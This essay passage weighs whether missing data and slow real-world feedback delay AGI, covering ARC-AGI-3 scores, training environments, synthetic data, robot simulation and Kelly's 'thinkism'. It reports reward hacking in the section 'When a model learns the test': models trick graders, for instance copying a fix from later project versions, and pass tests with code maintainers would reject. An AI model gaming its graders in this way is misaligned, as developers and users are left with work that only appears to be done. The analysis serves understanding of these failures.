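Coding is the main exception because published code is the work itself, so a model that predicts the next line of a working program is also writing a program. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing code. He thinks most other jobs lack comparable data now.

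Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a developer could write a simulator and have a model play itself millions of times. Claude is weak at the game because its training left out practice that a datacentre could supply. That makes Dominion a weaker example than it seems of a skill an AI must learn in the real world.

Reed's example of drones is more convincing, because nobody can buy data on how a new drone performs in battle until someone has flown it there. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several new designs would help Ukraine most in the war. He adds that today's AI could help an engineer improve a drone, but couldn't produce a better one from start to finish without advice from soldiers and without seeing its first prototypes crash.

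Most office work falls somewhere between Dominion and the drone. Law firms keep contract drafts with every change marked, insurers keep records of claims and payouts, and hospitals keep notes on treatments and how patients fared. AI companies mostly don't have these records of people doing the job. Reed urges the owners of such data to use their bargaining power, and says Europe has a rich stockpile from its long history in science and industry. This fits badly with his claim that for most tasks the data "does not exist at all". Signing a contract for an existing archive might take a developer months, rather than the years it would have to wait for practice that nobody has yet done.

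An archive still can't fully replace practice. A hospital's records show how a patient responded to the treatment she received, but not how she would have responded to another one. They also rarely include the options a doctor considered and rejected, or all the reasons for her decision. A model trained on these records could learn to imitate good doctors, much as the first AlphaGo learned to imitate strong players, but it would need another source of feedback to find out where the doctors were wrong.

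Companies can also pay people to create records. In June 2025, Patel noted in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that developers had no large collection of records of people using computer programs, comparable to the text they had used to train language models. He expected this to slow progress on AI that operates a computer for its user. By December, a supply chain of companies was building environments in which AI models could practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. The lack of data in 2025 was therefore a reason to expect delay and expense, but not a permanent obstacle.

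### Could a better learner do without the data?

The main reply to Reed is that people learn from much less experience than AI does. Davidson gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, which is many orders of magnitude less practice than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. If automated researchers found an algorithm that could learn from as little experience as people do, an AI might become good at an unfamiliar job after only a few weeks of doing it.

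But the teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what road signs mean, and the 20 hours add a small amount of specific practice. The example supports the fast view only if an AI's general training prepares it for law or management as thoroughly as childhood prepares a person for driving. An AI's sample efficiency in a new job therefore depends largely on how well its earlier training transfers.

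Yudkowsky took the idea to its extreme in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He argued that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He thought scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their observations, so a much better reasoner could learn a great deal from very little data.

This argument works best in physics, because a few short physical laws apply everywhere. An AI could learn about every other falling object by watching an apple fall, but not about what customers want.

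There is also a hard lower limit. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible products, exactly one of which customers want, and no reason to favour any of them. Each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of those that remain, so even a perfect reasoner needs about ten answers:

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10

General knowledge would reduce this number, since most of the 1,000 products are probably silly. But it can't reduce the number to zero unless it already singles out the right product. Ten is small compared with the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played, which favours the fast view. The length of the wait depends on whether each answer takes an afternoon of interviews or a full product launch.

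Reed replies that no gain in efficiency helps if there is no relevant data. This is true, but it shows only that a system needs some experience of a job, which is consistent with the fast view. The AI could become an excellent learner in the datacentre and then get its 20 hours of experience in each profession outside it.

The first of his two further answers is that AI has a poor record of improving in this way. He cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in model performance for a given amount of computing power to better data rather than better algorithms. Patel's study with Jerry Han reached a similar result for pretraining. Past progress therefore gives little reason to expect a sudden leap to human efficiency, though automated researchers could look for one much harder than people have.

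Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Evolution shaped human learning on a vast range of real problems, and he thinks AI researchers would need a similarly varied set to compare algorithms. This is his best answer to Davidson, because it applies even if a very efficient algorithm exists. But the test problems only need to be varied, so they don't have to come from the economy if games and puzzles are varied enough.

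A less efficient learner may also be good enough. In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt expects AI to make up for poor sample efficiency by using far more data and many more training environments than a person could. A developer has to train a model only once for each job and can then run any number of copies, so it can justify giving the model much more practice than a single employee could get. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

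Greenblatt also points out, as Eth and Davidson do, that the largest training runs use far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with as little computation, the chips for a vastly superhuman system would already exist. He infers that AIs will either learn less efficiently than people at first or need much more computation for each example. In the second case, an AI that needs little practice would be expensive to train, and could spread more slowly from one profession to the next.

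### Learning after the job begins

In 2025, Patel thought the most serious problem was that models don't improve while they work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. A new human editor might have started no better, but would have noticed what the audience liked and improved over the following months.

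Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from the instructions alone. Patel argues that no instructions would be good enough, and that they are all a user can give a model. He grants that models do learn within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one improved. But it lost this understanding when the session ended, and a summary carried over to the next session left out too much.

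Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, existing AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He expected that once AI could learn on the job, copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, so the model might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithm.

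Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he put even odds on this kind of learning by the end of 2028, because automated AI research would bring forward discoveries that might otherwise come in 2032. He also described a cruder method from *AI 2027*, in which a developer retrains a model every week, and eventually every day, on new data that includes its recent work. Greenblatt thought simple retraining of this kind would probably be enough for AI to do Patel's podcasting tasks. In his view, AI differs from people in degree, learning less from each example and judging less reliably whether it did well.

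In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, developers are wasting money by training them in advance to use a browser or Excel, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. But a developer could reasonably train these skills in advance and still expect models to learn on the job soon, since the skills earn money now and might help AI to automate the research needed to make such learning possible. Patel's view is now close to this. In November 2026 he still thought that models lack basic learning abilities, but he no longer saw this as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI.

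Researchers have made some progress on changing a model's weights after release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a new passage and then update its weights on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after ordinary training on the text. But as the model learned more passages, it got worse at the earlier ones. This long-standing problem, called catastrophic forgetting, would make a model unreliable in a job where it had to remember earlier clients while learning about new ones.

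A more practical approach is to improve the model's notes without changing its weights. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its memory while it plays unfamiliar games, at regular intervals and whenever it loses or reaches a new level. It rates each note from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something it has confirmed repeatedly, so that an early mistake is less likely to mislead it later. This addresses one weakness in Patel's saxophone lesson, because the agent that writes the notes can check them against its next attempt. The method doesn't help with anything that is hard to put into words.

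### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct test of whether AI can learn by doing is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things can bounce or fall. A player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then win, over several levels that build on one another.

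The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level the AI completes, the formula is:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of moves a fairly efficient human needed on a first attempt, and a is the number the AI needed. If the human took 10 moves and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1%. An AI that takes fewer moves than the human gets limited extra credit. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the easy first level is worth a fifteenth of the total. An AI that matched the human move count on the first level of every game but completed no other levels would therefore score 6.7%.

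In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two later models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Then on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. It excluded games that didn't meet this standard. Many games had six or more successful players. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so an AI that matches it does better than an average member of the public.

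ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

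| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing models. The 99.9% is not comparable with 0.50%, or with other companies' scores on the Standard harness, because it combines a better model with a better memory. But it may be the fairer score for comparing Astra with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

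Memory was clearly a large part of the problem. With memory, Astra scored almost as well using no extra reasoning as using the most. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. But tripling the best score from March would have raised it to only 1.5%, so better memory alone probably can't explain the rise since then.

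The way Astra played is also evidence that skills carry over. It invented a compact, code-like notation for each game to record objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it run programs in a separate test, it wrote its own maze solver and then added a model of moving guards. OpenAI had trained it heavily on code, and it appears to have used its coding skill to understand games it had never seen.

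Astra may have had more relevant practice than this suggests. The games behind the score are private, so it couldn't have memorised the answers, but a developer can train a model on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* raises this concern because Google's Gemini 3, while solving an older ARC puzzle, used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, though nobody had given it the numbering or told it which test it was taking. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes practice on similar games less useful but doesn't rule it out.

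A score can also be misleading when people have prepared the AI for the test. In one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Where the harness helped, the skill came from the researchers' strategy. ARC Prize therefore leaves such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

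ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but Astra proved this wrong within six months. It learned these games in fewer moves than most successful human players, which is evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has practised. However, the 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

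The test still covers only learning within a session, which Patel had already granted in 2025. People can finish each game in about 20 minutes, every move produces an immediate and predictable result, and the score doesn't count improvement from one game to the next. Learning a job takes months, and the employee often has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a success or failure. Greg Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that was AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

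Astra did much worse on long professional tasks. On 2 November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which tests AI agents on tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, and allows up to eight hours for each task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded at 12% of the tasks and Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

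There are reasons to treat these scores with caution. Safety filters lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra comes first if the three fields that triggered the filters are left out. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit when models seem to need more of it. A model that scores zero can also still be useful to lawyers, because it may do many parts of a case well and fail to complete the whole task. An executive at Harvey, which makes legal software, said in OpenAI's own announcement that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does".

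The result in law is a problem for Reed as well as for his opponents. Lawyers work in text and courts publish many judgments, so his explanation for AI's skill at coding suggests it should be fairly good at law too. It may fail because the published record leaves out how lawyers search files and decide what matters, as Reed would expect, or because the tasks are long and one mistake ruins them. SemiAnalysis plans to update the test every three to six months. If missing practice is the main cause, scores should rise fastest in the fields where developers buy the most training data. If they rise about equally everywhere, including in fields nobody trained for, Astra's success with unfamiliar games was an early sign of a more general ability.

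## Can simulation, AI-made data and automatic grading replace feedback from the world?

If AI systems lack practice in law or finance, developers can try to provide it inside a datacentre by building simulated workplaces, having AI write examples and using a program to grade the results. Reed claims that AI can't become generally competent until it is widely used in the economy, but that holds only if these methods fail for most jobs.

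### How developers build and score practice

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the outcome. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies, give the example of an imitation Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. The model must find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones.

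A common way to decide which of a model's attempts to encourage is to subtract the average score from each attempt's score. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed and a success scores 1, the average is 0.03, so each success gets +0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. If all 64 fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A task therefore has to be hard, but one the model can sometimes complete. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this kind of training started to work partly because pretraining had made models good enough to earn some reward. The same condition applies to every new profession. All the models scored zero on the law tasks in SemiAnalysis's test, so a developer would probably have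 to start with easier legal tasks.

Mechanize sells software engineering tasks to AI developers, and Reed says an engineer there spends a week fixing each failure. Its engineers have AI agents write most of the code. Thinking of a task and writing a first version of its grader is usually the easy part, and the engineers spend most of the week making the grader fair and consistent. Mechanize describes a flawed task in which the model was instructed to submit its work to a project's main branch. The model submitted it to the main branch of its own copy of the project, but the grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero.

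Mechanize's account is somewhat more encouraging than Reed's, because its ideal task combines several difficulties, such as a display bug that the model can understand only by questioning a simulated colleague. But building these tasks is slow. Mechanize has about 35 people, and even if each of them finished one task a week, they would make fewer than 2,000 a year.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and about $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. They cite Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing power to train on each task, so using a task often costs more than buying it. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Their interviewees said the main difficulty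 was keeping quality high while making more tasks.

### What changes if AI builds the environments

Greenblatt says AI already does much of this work. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), an interview with Patel, he says environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and how to structure them. He thinks removing the last two doublings of data from human experts would have made little difference.

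Patel replied that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which suggests that expert data is valuable. Greenblatt said that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending can be essential, but the price of a company that builds environments doesn't show how much of its work people will still have to do in future.

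AI can speed up the checking that takes most of an engineer's week. It could run a task hundreds of times, read every attempt and flag those where the score doesn't match the quality of the work. It is harder to check whether a simulated client behaves like a real one, because the model doing the checking may make the same mistakes about clients as the simulator. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. For now, he said, "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also complained of useless environments built on buggy, AI-coded copies of websites.

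AI can build practice tasks for AI research more easily than for any other job, because the real work already happens in the datacentre. Greenblatt suggests putting a subtle bug into the code that trains a small model and asking an AI to find it. A grader can then check the AI's answer against the planted bug. An AI could plant contradictory clauses in a contract in the same way, and models could get very good at finding them. But an AI can't use this method to train models to find the argument that would have persuaded a particular jury, because it doesn't know which argument that is.

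### Making data and filtering it

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning examples written by AI. In mathematics, an AI can generate many problems and solutions, a program checks them, and the next model trains on those that pass.

The result depends heavily on the check. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of the surviving answers that are correct is:

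p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Share correct if the model is right 10% of the time | Share correct if the model is right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can still produce a flawless set of examples if a perfect checker filters its answers, though it needs more attempts. If the checker instead accepts 10% of the wrong answers, more than 90% of the examples it lets through will be wrong. So the checker has to be most reliable where the model is weakest, which is where new data would be most useful. A proof checker can be that reliable, but a second language model that judges whether a business plan is sensible probably can't.

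Besides filtering data, developers can improve it by letting a model think longer. A model can think about a question for an hour, and a developer can then train its successor to reach the same answer in a minute. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way when its network learned from its own search. But the results of real games also corrected AlphaGo Zero, and a model that thinks for an hour about a marketing campaign gets no such correction.

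Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that AI-made data will get harder to produce as models improve. Developers now get much of their best data from experts or from things experts made, such as complex software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples than any that exist. When it invents a new training method, it also won't have millions of human explanations to learn from, because nobody will have written about the method yet. Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

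Even a twofold delay would matter a lot for a forecast of AGI within a year. Forethought's estimate also concerns AI research, where a developer can test whether its synthetic data helped by training a model on it. A law firm can't test an AI-written trial strategy so easily.

### When a model learns the test

Training rewards whatever raises the score, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. If 1% of a model's attempts solve a problem and another 1% trick the grader, training reinforces both equally. Tricks can be easier to repeat than solutions, so the model may come to rely mostly on them. This is called reward hacking, and it is a form of Goodhart's law. In some coding tasks, for instance, a model can look up later versions of the project and copy the actual fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment.

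A grader can also miss part of what matters even when nobody cheats. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automatic tests on its repair. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, 265 of which had passed the tests. The repairs covered 95 problems in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written a repair.

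Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. METR's finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI repairs already includes this adjustment. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their adjusted test scores.

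Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Reed describes the graders as AI, but they were ordinary software tests. That makes the result more troubling for the fast view, because code is supposed to be easy to check. But each model had only one attempt and got no comments from the maintainers, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

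METR's study is good evidence that test scores exaggerate usefulness, but weak evidence that the gap grows as models improve. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. If developers had been training models to pass tests at the expense of good code, acceptance should have stalled, but it rose too.

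Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular repair, and a different repair that works may fail them. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so overly strict tests don't explain the main result.

Developers could write better graders. Mechanize combines tests with an AI that marks work against written criteria, which is more flexible but less consistent than tests alone. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* says existing graders couldn't judge whether code would be easy to maintain, or whether an early decision would cause trouble later. A few thousand decisions by maintainers might be enough to train a much better grader, which could then score millions of attempts. Developers would then still need feedback from the world, but much less than if people had to judge every attempt.

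### Can AI researchers measure learning itself?

Patel's main reply to the grading problem is that automated researchers don't need a reliable test for every profession. They can look for a better way of learning and measure that instead. Patel suggests measuring how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A more ambitious measure is how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

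Reed asks how a future Claude could tell, from test results alone, whether its successor was better at becoming president. On Patel's view, Claude would only need to know that the successor learned faster, because the successor could then learn politics. Forethought adds that learning methods often transfer even when trained networks don't, as with AlphaZero.

Wu's objection still applies, because defining measures that a system can't game requires its own data and environments. As a partial answer, Forethought proposes that researchers develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as an online role-playing game, specialised accounting software or an awkward government computer system. Success on tasks not used to develop the method would be much harder to fake. But if automated researchers tried thousands of methods and kept whichever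 did best on these tasks, they would be optimising for those tasks too, and would need a steady supply of new ones.

Prediction of unseen text has the longest record of the measures Patel lists. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They show the average penalty, or loss, on a fixed set of data that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for newer models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99).

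Pachocki says that abilities nobody had predicted appeared as the loss fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This supports Patel's idea that a single general measure can track progress elsewhere. But Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear next. Researchers can tell from a lower loss that a model has improved, but not whether it can run a hospital ward.

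Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The data come from OpenAI's codebase, so the figures measure how well models predict code and may be less relevant to other kinds of work.

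The slow period counts against using loss as the main measure. At 0.022 a year, loss fell by less than 0.07 over three years, while developers introduced reasoning models and AI became far more useful. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. An automated researcher that tracked only loss would have missed this major advance.

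A developer can also deliberately make a model's loss a poor guide to its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so had a poor loss on ordinary text. They worry that developers could use such tricks to evade a legal or voluntary limit. A developer could also lower a model's loss by training it on more text that resembled the test, without making it generally better. Using several unrelated measures, as Patel suggests, makes both problems less serious.

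### Who made the data better?

Patel still has to explain where the data for a better learner would come from. His main evidence is his study with Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public dataset and one public model design from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

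Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the computing power a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

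A filter like this fits Patel's inference that ordinary machine-learning researchers made these gains. Greenblatt agrees that automated researchers could test such changes by training small models on different data. If they are right, the importance of data doesn't prevent automated progress in pretraining.

The study supports this inference only for filtering. In his reply to critics, Patel also credits synthetic data, but he and Han write that they did not investigate methods of generating it, or data from human experts. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same collection of web pages. Better selection can't add a record of a negotiation that nobody put online, and selecting from the same pages will eventually stop producing improvements.

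The models were also tiny. Training the largest took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor data as well as good. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure. The gains from data and design also overlap. Changing both improved efficiency by about 57% a year, or roughly 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. Data probably contributed more than design at this scale, but that is weak evidence about what produced the best models of 2026.

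Patel and Han say that pretraining isn't the most important part of recent progress, because so many gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning, which their study doesn't cover.

### Markets and choices nobody has made yet

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Each person knows things about their own circumstances, and prices let people respond to one another without anyone collecting that knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why.

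Reed applies this to AI, though he says he isn't entirely sure he understands Hayek's argument. He thinks that for some tasks, the data an AI needs doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how many customers will buy a new kind of phone at a given price, because the customers haven't decided, and may not be able to until they have held one and seen what their friends bought. A simulator's predictions of their choices would only be guesses, and an AI that practised on them would learn the simulator's mistakes.

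This goes further than Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. An AI company could collect some of that knowledge by buying records or interviewing people, but neither can supply a decision that nobody has made.

The argument is strongest for work whose success depends on how people react to something new, such as launching a product, running an election campaign or setting a fashion. It also applies to much of investing, because other traders respond to a successful strategy and may make it unprofitable. It doesn't apply to proving a theorem, preparing a tax return under existing rules or checking a chip design for errors. Drug development does need real trials, but to learn how patients' bodies respond rather than what people prefer.

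Many jobs mix tasks that rely mostly on existing knowledge with tasks that depend on how people react. A lawyer drafting a routine contract mostly needs to know the law and what the client wants, but addressing a jury means persuading twelve strangers. Insurers and supermarkets have records of millions of past customer choices, which are a good guide to future choices as long as the product and the customers don't change much. A simulator built from such records could be useful for setting next week's price of milk but nearly useless for predicting demand for a new kind of food.

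Human experts have the same problem. A marketing director can't know how customers will react to a new product either, but companies still pay for her judgement. To qualify as AGI in that part of her job, AI would only need to guess as well as she does and learn as quickly from sales figures. The Hayekian argument limits how far any intelligence could get without trying things out, so it is a much stronger objection to claims about superintelligence in a datacentre than to claims about AI that matches people.

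Reed illustrates his point with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, but his plans are useless within about five minutes of play. Experienced players presumably do better because they have learned how to respond when a plan fails. Greenblatt thinks AI could learn that skill in a datacentre by practising in many different environments where it has to work out its situation quickly and mistakes have lasting consequences. Patel says in their interview that whether the skill would carry over to a company or a parliament is an empirical question.

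### Robots as a test of simulation

For years, engineers have trained robots in simulation and then tried them on real objects, so robotics offers some evidence about how much simulated practice carries over to the real world. No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which trains the robot's control program in many slightly different simulated worlds. In one attempt the floor is slippery, in another the robot's arm is 10% heavier, and in a third its motors respond late. The program has to do well on average across all of these worlds, and the real world is one more version of the task if it falls within their range.

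A program with a memory can also learn to adapt. If a robot's foot slips, the program can infer that the floor is slippery and change the robot's step. This is close to what Greenblatt hopes AI will learn to do in unfamiliar jobs.

Training in simulation has worked well for some kinds of movement. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They used data from real flights to correct the simulator. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described HITTER, a humanoid robot that learned its table tennis strokes in simulation and sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with a person.

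Hands are harder to simulate because tiny differences in friction, softness and position can decide whether a gripped object slips, and simulators only approximate the forces involved. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube in randomised simulations and reported in 2019 that it succeeded 60% of the time when the solution needed 15 turns, and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A separate program worked out which turns to make, so the failures came from handling the cube.

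Companies still want recordings of people working with their hands. Clark describes Tactus, a fabric glove that senses touch and hand position, which Meta designed to collect data on how people handle objects. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. That would be a big advance, but plumbers and surgeons do much harder work with their hands.

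Real robots also wear out and overheat, which changes how they move. In 2025, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia trained humanoid robots to copy athletic human movements in a project called ASAP. The simulated and real robots moved differently, so the team recorded the real ones, trained a network to correct the simulator and continued training in the corrected version. During the experiments, motors overheated and two robots were damaged.

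Unusual events cause trouble because randomisation covers only what the engineers thought to vary. Swift's developers had not trained it to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on after one if the drone still works. A change in lighting could also make Swift fail. Engineers could add crashes and different lighting to the simulator once they knew about these problems, but they usually need a real robot to discover them.

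Swift and ASAP both needed some real data, but far less than they would have needed to learn everything in the real world. That is encouraging for the fast view, and the same approach could work for office jobs. A developer could train a model on thousands of varied simulated clients and correct the simulations using records of real clients. But robot engineers can use the laws of physics to predict roughly how a falling object behaves. Nobody has equations that predict as accurately how a client reacts to bad news, so a developer would know less about how widely to vary the simulated clients and would need more contact with real ones to find out.

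## How fast can experiments and deployment in the world supply feedback?

If an AI that learned law or management in simulation still needs some real cases, the delay to AGI depends on how long each case takes to produce a result and how many cases have to happen one after another.

### "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly argued that the delay would be long. Thinkism is his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further contact with the world. He imagines that an AI smarter than people appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

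Kelly was replying to a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. He says that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the experiments that would settle it haven't been done yet. Those experiments take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Someone would also have to check a fast simulation of a cell against real cells.

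AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has since made part of that scenario look less absurd. Kelly's essay underrates how much such a program can learn from old experiments. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over several decades, and it would have had little to learn from without them.

Kelly argues well against the idea that AGI would transform the world overnight. His argument is a much weaker case against AGI arriving within a year, because he accepts that smarter-than-human AI may well appear by 2045 and disputes only what would follow.

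Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of the same limits. Amodei worked as a biologist before he became chief executive of Anthropic. He rejects both an instant transformation and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add little, and suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that might limit what intelligence can do:

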